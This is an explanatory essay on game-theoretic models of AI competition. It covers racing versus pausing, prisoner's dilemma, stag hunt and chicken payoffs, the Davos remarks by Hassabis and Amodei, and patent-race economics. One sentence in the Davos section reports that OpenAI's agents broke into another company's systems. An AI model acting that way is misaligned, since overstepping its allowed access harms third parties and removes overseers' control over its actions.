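# Game Theory of AI Competition: Whether Rivalry Drives Capability and Makes It Unsafe

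## The argument that competition makes AI unsafe

The game theory of AI competition is the study of how companies and states act when each builds or uses artificial intelligence and its results depend on what the others do. Economists and political scientists applied game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with such situations, to price wars and arms races long before anyone applied it to AI. Much of the work on AI centers on the argument that competitors push each other to build AI faster, trust it with more and check it less than they would if they could all decide together.

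Many people inside the industry now accept some version of this argument. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means advancing AI only as fast as safety knowledge and institutions advance. According to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would require, according to Fortune (2026). They did not ask any company to slow down now.

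### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Rivalry makes each competitor build more capable AI sooner.
2. Rivalry makes each competitor hand more decisions to AI.
3. Each competitor gains by spending less on safety, because it keeps the gain and shares the loss.
4. No competitor can stop this alone, and competitors cannot easily bind one another.

The conclusion is that AI advances faster than is safe, even if every competitor understands the danger and would prefer a slower pace. The argument does not require any of them to be greedy or reckless.

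Capability here means the range and difficulty of tasks an AI system can complete. Autonomy is how much the system decides and does without a person approving each step. If a system writes whole programs but an engineer reads every line before it runs, the system has high capability and low autonomy. The frontier is the capability of the most advanced AI system that exists at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A race is a contest in which being ahead of rivals, or first, is worth more than the same progress made behind them. Much competition is not a race in this sense, since, for example, the second-best bakery in a town can make a decent living.

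Some of the argument's four premises can be true while others are false, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the rest, though people often present it as if it did. If buyers could easily tell safe AI from unsafe AI and would pay more for the safe kind, rivals would compete on safety as well as capability, and AI could arrive sooner without being any more dangerous. If the supply of computer chips fixed how fast anyone could train a new model, rivalry could hardly speed up AI progress, but it could still make AI less safe by leading a company to skip a month of testing to launch ahead of a competitor.

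There is some reason to take the chip case seriously. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes developers competing for limited supplies of semiconductors, memory and energy. It also describes companies withholding research they might once have published, which slows the spread of ideas between them. This secrecy results from rivalry, and it counts against the premise that rivalry speeds up AI.

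Competition can be dangerous even if no firm cuts back on safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose only when to stop advancing their technology. The model has no safety spending, and the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both can keep going forever, which makes the disaster certain to happen eventually. Evidence that AI companies test their products thoroughly would therefore answer the premise about safety spending without refuting the conclusion that competition makes AI unsafe.

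### How automated the economy is

The premise about handing over decisions applies to far more than the companies that build AI. If it holds across many industries, it leads towards an automated economy, in which AI systems do most of the producing, trading and deciding within firms.

No country has such an economy today. Software development at AI companies comes closest. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. This self-reported figure measures how much code Claude produces and gives little information about who makes the decisions. In January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described engineers who let the model write the code and then edit it themselves, according to a transcript published by the World Economic Forum.

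Semafor called adoption slow and uneven in the areas where AI would have real economic impact, and found the return on investment hard to measure. Investors have moved faster than users. Connor Martin's September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection that capital spending on AI will reach as much as 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. Claims about competition in an automated economy are therefore mostly forecasts, unlike those about competition between AI developers, which concern what companies are doing now.

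### Three different contests

"The AI race" can refer to a contest between developers, between firms that use AI, or between states.

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build the most capable models, which attract revenue, investment and the best researchers. The premises about speed and safety spending apply most directly to these developers because they decide when to train a model and how long to test it.

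Firms that use AI mostly buy it from other companies. An insurer that lets software settle claims in minutes may take customers from one whose staff need a week. Neither insurer has made AI more capable, but the slower one now has a reason to take its staff out of the process too. This kind of competition pushes firms to give AI more autonomy, and it could continue even if every developer stopped improving its models.

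States compete for military and economic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines an actor as racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its decisions about AI serve mainly to speed up its own development so that it gets there before others. AGI means AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do. A state that races would therefore prioritize avoiding rules that slow its own developers and trying to slow its competitors' developers. Governments are better able to slow competitors than companies are, because they can ban chip exports.

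The distinction matters most for remedies. A national law could bind every developer in one country, which would address much of the fourth premise for those companies, but it would not bind a foreign government.

### The basic ideas of game theory

Overfishing has the same structure as the premise about safety spending and is easier to quantify. Two boats fish the same lake. If both fish lightly, each might earn $10,000 a season. A boat that fishes heavily catches an extra $9,000 worth of fish, but it also depletes the stock, which costs each boat $6,000. The table gives earnings in thousands of dollars, with boat A first and boat B second.

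| | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A fishes lightly** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **A fishes heavily** | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

The boats are the players, meaning the parties who choose. Each number is a payoff, which measures how good an outcome is for one player. If B fishes lightly, A earns 13 by fishing heavily and 10 by fishing lightly. If B fishes heavily, A earns 7 by fishing heavily and 4 by fishing lightly. Heavy fishing is better for A either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same holds for B, so both fish heavily and earn 7 each.

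That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A boat that switched to light fishing by itself would drop from 7 to 4. Yet each boat is 3 worse off than if both had fished lightly. The cause is an externality, a cost that one party's choice puts on another who has no say in it. A boat that fishes heavily gains an extra 9 for itself but does 12 of damage to the lake's earnings, which the two boats share equally.

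A developer that spends less on safety is like a fisher who fishes heavily. A developer that shortens its testing keeps the time it saves and the customers it wins by launching early. If its system then causes a disaster, the harm also reaches its rivals and everyone else.

But the argument needs more than a shared loss. Suppose heavy fishing by one boat made each boat lose 10 instead of 6. The boat fishing heavily would then gain 9 and lose 10, so both boats would fish lightly without an agreement. By the same reasoning, the prospect of an AI disaster that would destroy the company responsible should make that company careful, however many others the disaster would also harm. This is probably the most natural objection to the third premise.

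*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) rejects it. In the paper's model, the winner gains a sizeable advantage, and the prospect of coming second makes waiting so much less valuable that players deploy their systems as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. This is possible because AI differs from the lake, where A's heavy fishing does the same damage whatever B does. A catastrophe that ends everything can happen only once, so a company that expects its rival to press on faces much of the risk whether or not it holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader's technology matters, a firm that stays just behind the leader adds no risk. Holding back then does very little to make the company safer, and it loses the winner's advantage. The argument applies less to a company that thinks its rivals would follow its example, because that company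 has much more to gain by stopping.

Some harms from AI are not shared in this way either. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who can skip safety procedures to save money and move faster, but the risk falls on the developer who skips them. A chatbot that gives customers wrong refunds causes roughly this kind of harm, since the company that deployed it pays. When the developer bears the risk, most of the externality disappears, and speed is the only remaining reason to skip safety procedures. The third premise is therefore strongest for disasters whose harm could not be confined to the company at fault.

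### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than AI. In the 1930s the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with equations in which each country's spending on weapons rises in response to the other's. Around 1980 economists began to model patent races, in which firms spend on research to reach an invention first. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues produced the first model of an AI race in 2013. In it, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a disaster leaves all of them with a payoff of zero. This shared disaster is the main addition in the AI models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as in the patent-race literature, a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. They add a common risk, so they ask how far the firms will go before stopping.

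### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with remarks from the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos. These remarks have become the usual illustration of the fourth premise. They come from two separate sessions, though people often combine them.

Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the answer from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

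The other was a joint session with Amodei on 20 January. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, though it would take coordination. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, but he replied that he preferred Hassabis's estimate of five to ten. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei that he could just slow down. He said he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them.

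Fudenberg and Koh attribute a line near the end, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," to Amodei, as does the report they cite, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The transcripts from the World Economic Forum and from Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute it to Hassabis, who was responding to the suggestion that everyone should hope for AGI to take longer. So Hassabis endorsed a universal pause, while Amodei wished for more time and explained why he did not expect to get it.

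Wright called Hassabis's January answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. That seems right, but Hassabis has since taken a more specific position. In July, Semafor reported, he called for a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown between labs if it found major risks. Companies can also stop some work alone for a while, as OpenAI did with its model training after its agents broke into another company's systems that month, but it is unclear whether a pause by one company slows the others.

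People also disagree about where the obstacle lies. Amodei said at Davos that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident they could work it out. On that view, the fourth premise is mainly about states. Martin sees the same obstacle between the American companies, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors had just pushed down AI stocks after the companies' leaders called for restraint.

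Martin, Axios and Transformer all describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, as in the game on the lake. Hassabis's answer does not quite fit this description. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would want everyone to pause, but would then be tempted to carry on in secret while the others kept their word. Someone who would really stop once everyone else had is playing a different game, and mostly needs to know that the others have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that either game can arise, depending on how large the risk is relative to the profit from going further.

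## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

Fudenberg and Koh find that the size of the risk determines which game developers are playing, and this also holds in a much simpler setting. Two developers, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. Suppose first that AI cannot cause a disaster. If both pause or both race, neither gets ahead and each earns 5. If only one races, it earns 9 and the other earns 1.

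Racing can also cause a disaster that leaves both developers with −10. The probability of disaster is p when one developer races and p + q when both do. A lone racer therefore earns 9 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, an average of 9 − 19p. The numbers are illustrative, but changing p and q alone can produce three different games.

### Three games from one story

Let p be 0.1 and q be 0, so that a second racer adds no danger. The average payoffs, with A's first, are:

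| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | −0.1, 7.1 |
| **A races** | 7.1, −0.1 | 3.5, 3.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the fishing game. Both developers race and earn 3.5 each, though they would earn 5 each if both paused. A promise to pause is worth little because each developer gains 2.1 by breaking it while the other pauses. A fine of more than 2.1 for racing would remove that gain, and a fine of more than 3.6 would make pausing better even against a rival that races.

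Raising p to 0.3 changes the game:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | −2.3, 3.3 |
| **A races** | 3.3, −2.3 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses, since racing alone yields only 3.3, but still prefers to race if B races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a parable of Rousseau's that Boris Babic and Brian Wong retell in Fortune (2026), in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt is at p = 4/19, or about 0.21, where racing alone yields exactly 5.

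A player in the stag hunt needs confidence in its rival, but does not need anyone to punish cheating. If A thinks B will pause with probability x, A's expected payoff is 5x − 2.3(1 − x) from pausing and 3.3x + 0.5(1 − x) from racing. The two are equal at x = 0.62, so A should pause only if it is at least 62% confident that B will. That is a high level of confidence for competitors who can't see inside each other's data centers.

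Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, illustrates the same game with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle in either apartment will burn the whole house down. Neither tenant would light candles if they lived there alone. But if the neighbor lights candles, abstaining doesn't save the house, so each might as well enjoy their own. Conitzer finds it strange that both tenants would light candles, since not lighting them seems the natural default. The best explanation he can offer is habit. The tenants got used to small, harmless candles, and each still expects the other to light one now that the shops sell only large ones. AI developers may likewise have learned, when pushing ahead was less dangerous, to expect it from their rivals.

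For the third game, return p to 0.1 and let q be 0.3. Only the payoff when both race changes, from 3.5 to −1.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | −0.1, 7.1 |
| **A races** | 7.1, −0.1 | −1, −1 |

Each developer now wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. This is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. There are two equilibria in which one developer races and the other pauses. Each wants to be the one that races, so each has a reason to look unable to stop. It might promise investors a launch date, for example, but if both developers do this, both end up racing.

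Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each player chooses at random, racing 70% of the time. Both then race 49% of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is about 24%.

With p at 0.1, the example becomes chicken only if q is above 0.24. Two independent projects, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, would give a q of 0.09. So chicken requires the rivalry itself to be dangerous, for instance because two closely matched developers both skip tests that either would have run without a rival.

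If p and q are both 0.3, pausing is better whatever the rival does, and the problem disappears. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) compares this kind of case to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because almost nobody would gain from it.

### Does the race repeat?

Developers usually launch a series of models and see each other's launches, so a one-shot game describes much of their competition poorly. Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer pauses until the other races, then races forever. A developer that breaks the pause gets 7.1 once and 3.5 in every later round, while one that keeps it gets 5 every round.

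Whether a developer gains from restraint depends on δ, the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the pause is at least as good as breaking it if 5 ≥ 7.1(1 − δ) + 3.5δ, which means δ must be at least (7.1 − 5)/(7.1 − 3.5), or about 0.58. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the competition will soon end. Secrecy raises the threshold, to 0.84 if a cheater could race for three rounds before its rival noticed.

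Even with enough patience, restraint is only one possible outcome. Suppose δ = 0.8 and each developer chooses either to race always or to pause until the other races. If both choose the conditional pause, each averages 5 per round. If only one does, it averages 2.78 and the constant racer averages 4.22. Two constant racers average 3.5 each. This is a stag hunt, and a developer should choose the conditional pause only if it is at least 48% confident that its rival has chosen it too. *Why AGI is not like climate change* similarly describes fishing as a prisoner's dilemma in the short run and a stag hunt in the long run, because a healthy fishery is worth far more than a quick profit.

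All of this depends on later rounds in which a cheater can be punished, and a race that someone can win permanently may not have any. Suppose racing alone for one round gives a player probability w of a permanent lead, after which the leader earns 7.1 in every round. Restraint then requires δ(1 − w) to be at least 0.58, so no amount of patience is enough if w is above about 42%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something like a high w. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes his 2024 argument that being months behind on AGI could mean "being permanently left behind", and that this makes any arms control agreement extremely unstable.

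By contrast, if a disaster ended the game and both developers got nothing afterward, the weight needed in the original example would fall from 0.58 to about 0.50, because a racer would also be risking its own future profits.

Some formal models combine repeated rounds with a finish line. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race of W development rounds in which an unsafe developer finishes sooner and takes the whole prize from a safe rival. Repetition is useful when players can punish each other for what they did earlier, but the paper focuses on developers who are always safe or always unsafe and so cannot do this.

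A known end date would undermine restraint even if developers could retaliate. In the last round, neither developer can retaliate later, so both race. Because both will race in the last round anyway, restraint in the round before it earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain date weakens this argument, but a player who thinks the end is near still has a low δ. Repeated play is therefore more likely to sustain restraint in ordinary product launches than in a contest for a decisive lead, which is probably the more dangerous of the two.

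### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Grace was among the early critics of the idea that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma. She starts with an ordinary arms race, in which weapons cost 1 and the better-armed player takes 10 from the other. Building is always better than not building, but both players would be better off if neither built. She then supposes that if anyone builds AI, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. Building alone is now worth −1 on average, while nobody building is worth 0. If one player builds, the other still does better by building too, so each wants to do whatever the other does. With her payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt at a 45% chance of doom, and above 90% neither player would build.

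*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, written in 2026 by a philosophy teacher, generalizes the argument. The game switches when the probability of disaster reaches G/(G+L), where G is what a player gains by winning and L is what it loses in a disaster, both compared with mutual restraint. In the example here, the gain is 4 and the loss is 15, so the switch comes at 4/19. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. It concludes that an agreement with China should be possible on the lab leaders' own estimates, at least as far as game theory is concerned.

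Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about states racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They call the game a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Their illustrative payoffs, read to fit that description, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for cheating, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being cheated. With those payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. The threshold is this low partly because being cheated is only slightly worse than mutual racing in these payoffs, and people who favor racing deny that the difference is so small.

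A race can also be a stag hunt for reasons unrelated to disaster. Babic and Wong think countries have more to gain by cooperating on AI than by competing. In the example with p = 0.1, if pausing together were worth 8 instead of 5, neither developer would want to race alone for 7.1.

One reply is that the prize is much bigger than these critics assume. A commenter on the forum post suggested that winning could be as good as doom is bad, because the winner could use the resources of the whole universe for its own values. The commenter added that fast progress might let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author answered that most decision-makers don't take life extension into account, though lab chiefs might. The size of the prize does affect the result. If a lone racer earned 19 instead of 9 when no disaster happened, the switch would move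 from 21% to 48%, and a 30% risk would again give a prisoner's dilemma.

Another reply is that losing would be intolerable. Hunter Ash, quoted in the post, argues that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", since a rival that secretly builds a controllable AI would leave everyone else helpless. A Lowy Institute article argues that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they see guaranteed defeat as worse.

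The post answers this well as far as the type of game goes. A player tempted to cheat on a pausing rival compares winning with pausing, so the cost of losing doesn't affect that choice. But it does affect how much trust the player needs. In the stag hunt with p = 0.3, lowering the loser's payoff without a disaster from 1 to −9 leaves the game a stag hunt but raises the confidence each player needs in the other from 62% to 85%. So Ash seems to be wrong about the type of game but could still be right that everyone will race.

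It may also be that nobody can pause. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. Each country chooses only between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Holding back then makes AGI safer but doesn't prevent it, and one country still gets the advantage of being first. The report's conclusion still depends on much the same comparison. If the perceived risks outweigh the first-mover advantage, cooperation becomes more stable, although the countries may still choose to accelerate.

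Other people doubt that there is a trap. The running example assumes that, apart from the risk, racing together is worth no more than pausing together. Someone who expects faster AI to bring better medicine and higher incomes would reject that. If racing together were worth 7 to each player without a disaster, it would average 5.3 at p = 0.1 and q = 0, more than the 5 from pausing together. Game theorists call this a deadlock, in which both players race and do better than if both had paused. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round of the race is a deadlock when taken alone, and mutual safety leaves the players better off over the whole race only once the accumulated risk passes about 13%.

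Conitzer shows that one model can produce several of these answers. He assumes that racing brings a player a benefit of 1 and that each racer does expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two racers adds up, r = 1/4 makes racing good for everyone, r = 3/4 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and r = 3/2 makes racing a mistake whatever the other player does. If a second racer adds no damage, r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt instead. He thinks the truth is probably between these two extremes and doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to settle it.

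Two-by-two games also leave out intermediate choices, such as how much effort to put into safety. Writing in Time in 2023, Grace listed other things that could change the game, including how much a slower pace improves safety and how far one party's safety work protects everyone. In one of her earlier models, a player faces a rival that does no safety work, and half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival. With a 7% chance of doom from unsafe AI, the player's best choice is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning. Grace argues that racing is not automatically the right response to a racing rival, though she admits that the models "probably aren't very good".

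### When players see different risks

Players act on the risk they perceive, and estimates of that risk vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Many others evidently thought the chance was lower. Two governments that took advice from different experts could easily think they were in different games.

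Suppose A believes p is 0.1 and B believes it is 0.3, with q at 0. A sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. B sees a stag hunt and would keep an agreement if it expected A to do the same. But B knows what A believes, so it expects A to race and races too. B estimates that racing alongside A is worth 0.5, compared with −2.3 for pausing alone. A treaty that relied on trust would fail here, even though one party wanted it. Persuading A that the risk is 30% would help more than any promise from B.

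Both players can end up racing even when they agree about the risk. If both believe p is 0.3 but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other sees a low risk and will race, neither can be more than 60% confident that the other will pause. Each needs 62% confidence to pause, so both race. Abraham and colleagues rule out this kind of failure by assuming that both countries have the same information and perceive the same benefits and risks.

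For this reason, a race between companies or states is weak evidence about which game they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The hurry shows what the cities believe, which may be wrong. Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma would look the same from outside as two in a stag hunt who don't trust each other, until each could verify that the other had stopped.

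## Economic theories of competition and innovation

Games in which developers choose whether to race or pause assume that racing makes AI arrive sooner. Economists have debated the broader claim, that competition speeds up innovation, since the 1940s. Competition makes it more urgent to be first, but it can also shrink the reward for being first or lead weaker firms to give up.

### Monopolists and challengers

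Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, argued in 1942 that large firms with market power do much of the innovating. Research is expensive and often fails, and a dominant firm has the profits to pay for it and a good chance of keeping the proceeds. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) traces to him the hypothesis that less competition can lead to more innovation. Size can also help a firm learn from its users, an advantage Schumpeter did not have in mind. *Competing Bandits* (2017) models firms whose software learns this way. Competition splits the users between them, so each firm learns more slowly than a monopolist would.

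Kenneth Arrow made the best-known argument on the other side in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compared a monopolist protected from new entrants with an outside inventor who licenses an invention to a competitive industry. If the monopolist already earns a profit of P and the invention would raise it to P′, the monopolist gains only P′ − P. The inventor has no existing profit to lose and can gain as much as P′. Economists call this the replacement effect because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it already earned.

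Suppose customers buy 10 − p units of a product when the price is p dollars, and each unit costs $6 to make. A monopolist charges $8, sells two units and earns $4. An invention that cut the unit cost to zero would raise its profit to $25, a gain of $21. An outside inventor could collect the full $25 in royalties. If the invention only cut the unit cost to $5, the monopolist would gain $2.25 and the inventor $4. The monopolist's incentive is therefore 16% weaker than the inventor's for the large invention and 44% weaker for the small one. Arrow proved that the ratio of the inventor's incentive to the monopolist's always shrinks as inventions get larger. The replacement effect should therefore do little to restrain a company that expects AGI to be worth far more than everything it sells now.

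Arrow's monopolist also differs from today's leading AI developers. Arrow wrote that a temporary monopoly open to new innovators was "more nearly competitive than monopolistic" for his purposes. His proof covers cheaper ways of making an existing product, but *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that new products can reverse the ranking. In its model, a monopolist that would sell both the old and new products gains more from innovating than a firm that would have to compete with the old product's seller, provided the new product is better, as a new AI model is usually meant to be.

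In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered what happens when a newcomer could get the invention instead. In the small-invention example, suppose an entrant wins the exclusive right to produce at $5 while the incumbent still produces at $6. If the two firms then compete by choosing how much to produce, the entrant earns $4 and the incumbent $1. If the incumbent wins the right, it remains a monopoly and earns $6.25. The incumbent would therefore pay up to $5.25 for the invention, and the entrant only $4. The incumbent has more at stake because a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together. Without the threat of entry, the invention would be worth only $2.25 to the incumbent.

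Economists soon disputed the conclusion that incumbents will keep winning. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell their patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. Reinganum (1983) objected that Gilbert and Newbery had left out uncertainty, which could reverse their result. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the results differed because of assumptions about who moves first. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, reviewed the dispute and found no entirely satisfactory assumption about the order of moves. The threat of entry gives the incumbent a reason to hurry, which matters more for the speed of AI development than who wins.

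### The patent race

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the invention goes to the highest bidder. Glenn Loury (1979), and then Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled a race whose finishing time nobody can predict. Each firm chooses a hazard rate, h, which is its probability per unit of time of making the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. The first firm to succeed receives a prize worth V, and the others receive nothing. In Lee and Wilde's version, each firm pays a running cost of x until someone succeeds.

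A firm's expected payoff is (hV − x)/(r + H), where h is the firm's discovery rate, V is the value of the prize, x is the firm's spending per unit of time, r is the discount rate, and H is the sum of all the firms' discovery rates. While the race lasts, the firm gains hV per unit of time on average and spends x. Dividing by r + H accounts for later money being worth less and for the chance that the race ends at any moment.

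Vickers shows that a firm does best by raising its discovery rate, h, until the marginal cost of doing so equals the prize, V, minus the firm's expected payoff from the race. The payoff is subtracted because a firm that makes the discovery wins the prize but gives up the value of still being in the race.

Suppose the prize is worth $8 billion and a discovery rate of h costs h² billion dollars per decade. Time is measured in decades and r = 1, a discount rate of roughly 10% a year. A firm on its own chooses h = 2, where the marginal cost of speed, 2h = 4, equals the prize of 8 minus the firm's payoff of 4. For two identical rivals, the rule reduces to 3h² − 6h − 8 = 0, so each chooses about 2.91. The table adds the case of two laboratories with one owner, who chooses both rates to maximize their combined payoff.

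| | Rate per laboratory | Total rate | Average wait for the discovery | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One firm, one laboratory** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.0 years | $4.00 billion |
| **One owner, two laboratories** | 1.56 | 3.12 | 3.2 years | $4.88 billion |
| **Two rival firms** | 2.91 | 5.83 | 1.7 years | $4.34 billion |

Adding a rival nearly triples the total rate, but part of the increase comes from having a second laboratory. Each increase in a laboratory's speed costs more than the last, so splitting the work is cheaper, which accounts for the rise from 2 to 3.12. Rivalry alone accounts for the rise from 3.12 to 5.83. When one rival makes the discovery, the other loses a place in the race that was worth $2.17 billion. A common owner would take that loss into account, but a rival ignores it. This externality, like the damage one fishing boat does to another's catch, leaves the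 two rivals about $0.5 billion poorer between them than the common owner.

More rivals strengthen the effect. When three laboratories compete, each chooses about 3.29, for a total of 9.86, while a common owner of all three would choose a total of 4.

The result depends partly on when firms pay. In Loury's version, they pay the whole cost at the start. With the same numbers, a single firm then chooses a rate of 1 and each of two rivals chooses about 0.94, so competition makes each firm try slightly less hard. The two rivals' total is still 1.88, compared with 1.39 for two laboratories under one owner, so rivalry raises the total rate by about a third, compared with 87% in Lee and Wilde's version. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they commit large sums to data centers in advance and pay researchers' salaries for as long as the work continues. Vickers combined the two kinds and could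 not say in general whether more rivals make each firm try harder.

Research budgets can be a misleading guide to how fast firms work. In Lee and Wilde's version, each rival works faster than a lone firm would, but its expected total spending, discounted to the start of the race, is $1.24 billion rather than $1.33 billion because the race ends sooner. Reinganum noticed this possibility, according to Vickers.

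In the same model, the replacement effect is much smaller once there is a rival. Suppose a firm has an old product that earns $2 billion a decade until someone makes the discovery. With no rival, the old product would lead the firm to slow its research from a speed of 2 to about 1.65, a drop of nearly a fifth. Against a newcomer with no old product, the firm would choose a speed of about 2.76 and the newcomer 2.89. The incumbent is then only about 5% slower than it would be without the old product, but it wins slightly less than half the time, which is the kind of reversal Reinganum described.

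### Competitors who give up

In these models, a firm that has worked for five years is no more likely to succeed next month than one that started yesterday, so no firm can pull ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) therefore argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such contests are not really races. In their first model, a firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience, and research is profitable for one firm alone but not for two if both stay to the end.

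Suppose one firm starts a month before the other. If both keep going, the leader will be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against an active rival. At that point the follower would still expect to lose money, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the beginning, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. The leader can then go at a monopolist's pace. If something similar happened in the worked example, the total rate would fall from 5.83 to 2.

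The follower stays in the race if it has some hope of overtaking the leader. It might be the first to make a preliminary discovery on which the final invention depends. Or the leader might learn about the follower's work only after a delay, which gives the follower time to catch up before the leader can respond. Fudenberg and colleagues find that competition can survive in both cases, but that it disappears again as the delay shrinks to zero.

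Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which each player can adjust its effort along the way. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The model has no randomness, so a player that is far enough behind has no reason to continue. The size of that gap depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added chance and found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort increases as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a two-stage race.

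*Racing with uncertainty*, an experimental paper with the same title as the 1987 article, found only limited support for the theory in the laboratory. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close behind, and the contest did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Laggards may therefore be more persistent than the models predict, which would support the first premise.

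AI developers also compete in a series of races, since each new model is followed by another. In Vickers's model of such a series, fierce competition between the firms' products can make one firm more and more dominant, while milder competition lets firms keep overtaking each other. A price war between developers could therefore weaken the rivalry that is supposed to drive later progress.

### The inverted U

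Philippe Aghion and four co-authors tried to reconcile these effects in 2005. In their theory, tougher price competition encourages innovation by firms that are level with their rivals and discourages it by firms that have fallen behind. Suppose two level firms earn 4 each, and either would earn 8 by moving ahead, a gain of 4. If tougher competition cuts the profit of level firms to 1, the gain from moving ahead rises to 7, so both have more reason to innovate. But a laggard that earns nothing would now gain only 1 by drawing level, down from 4, so it has less reason to innovate.

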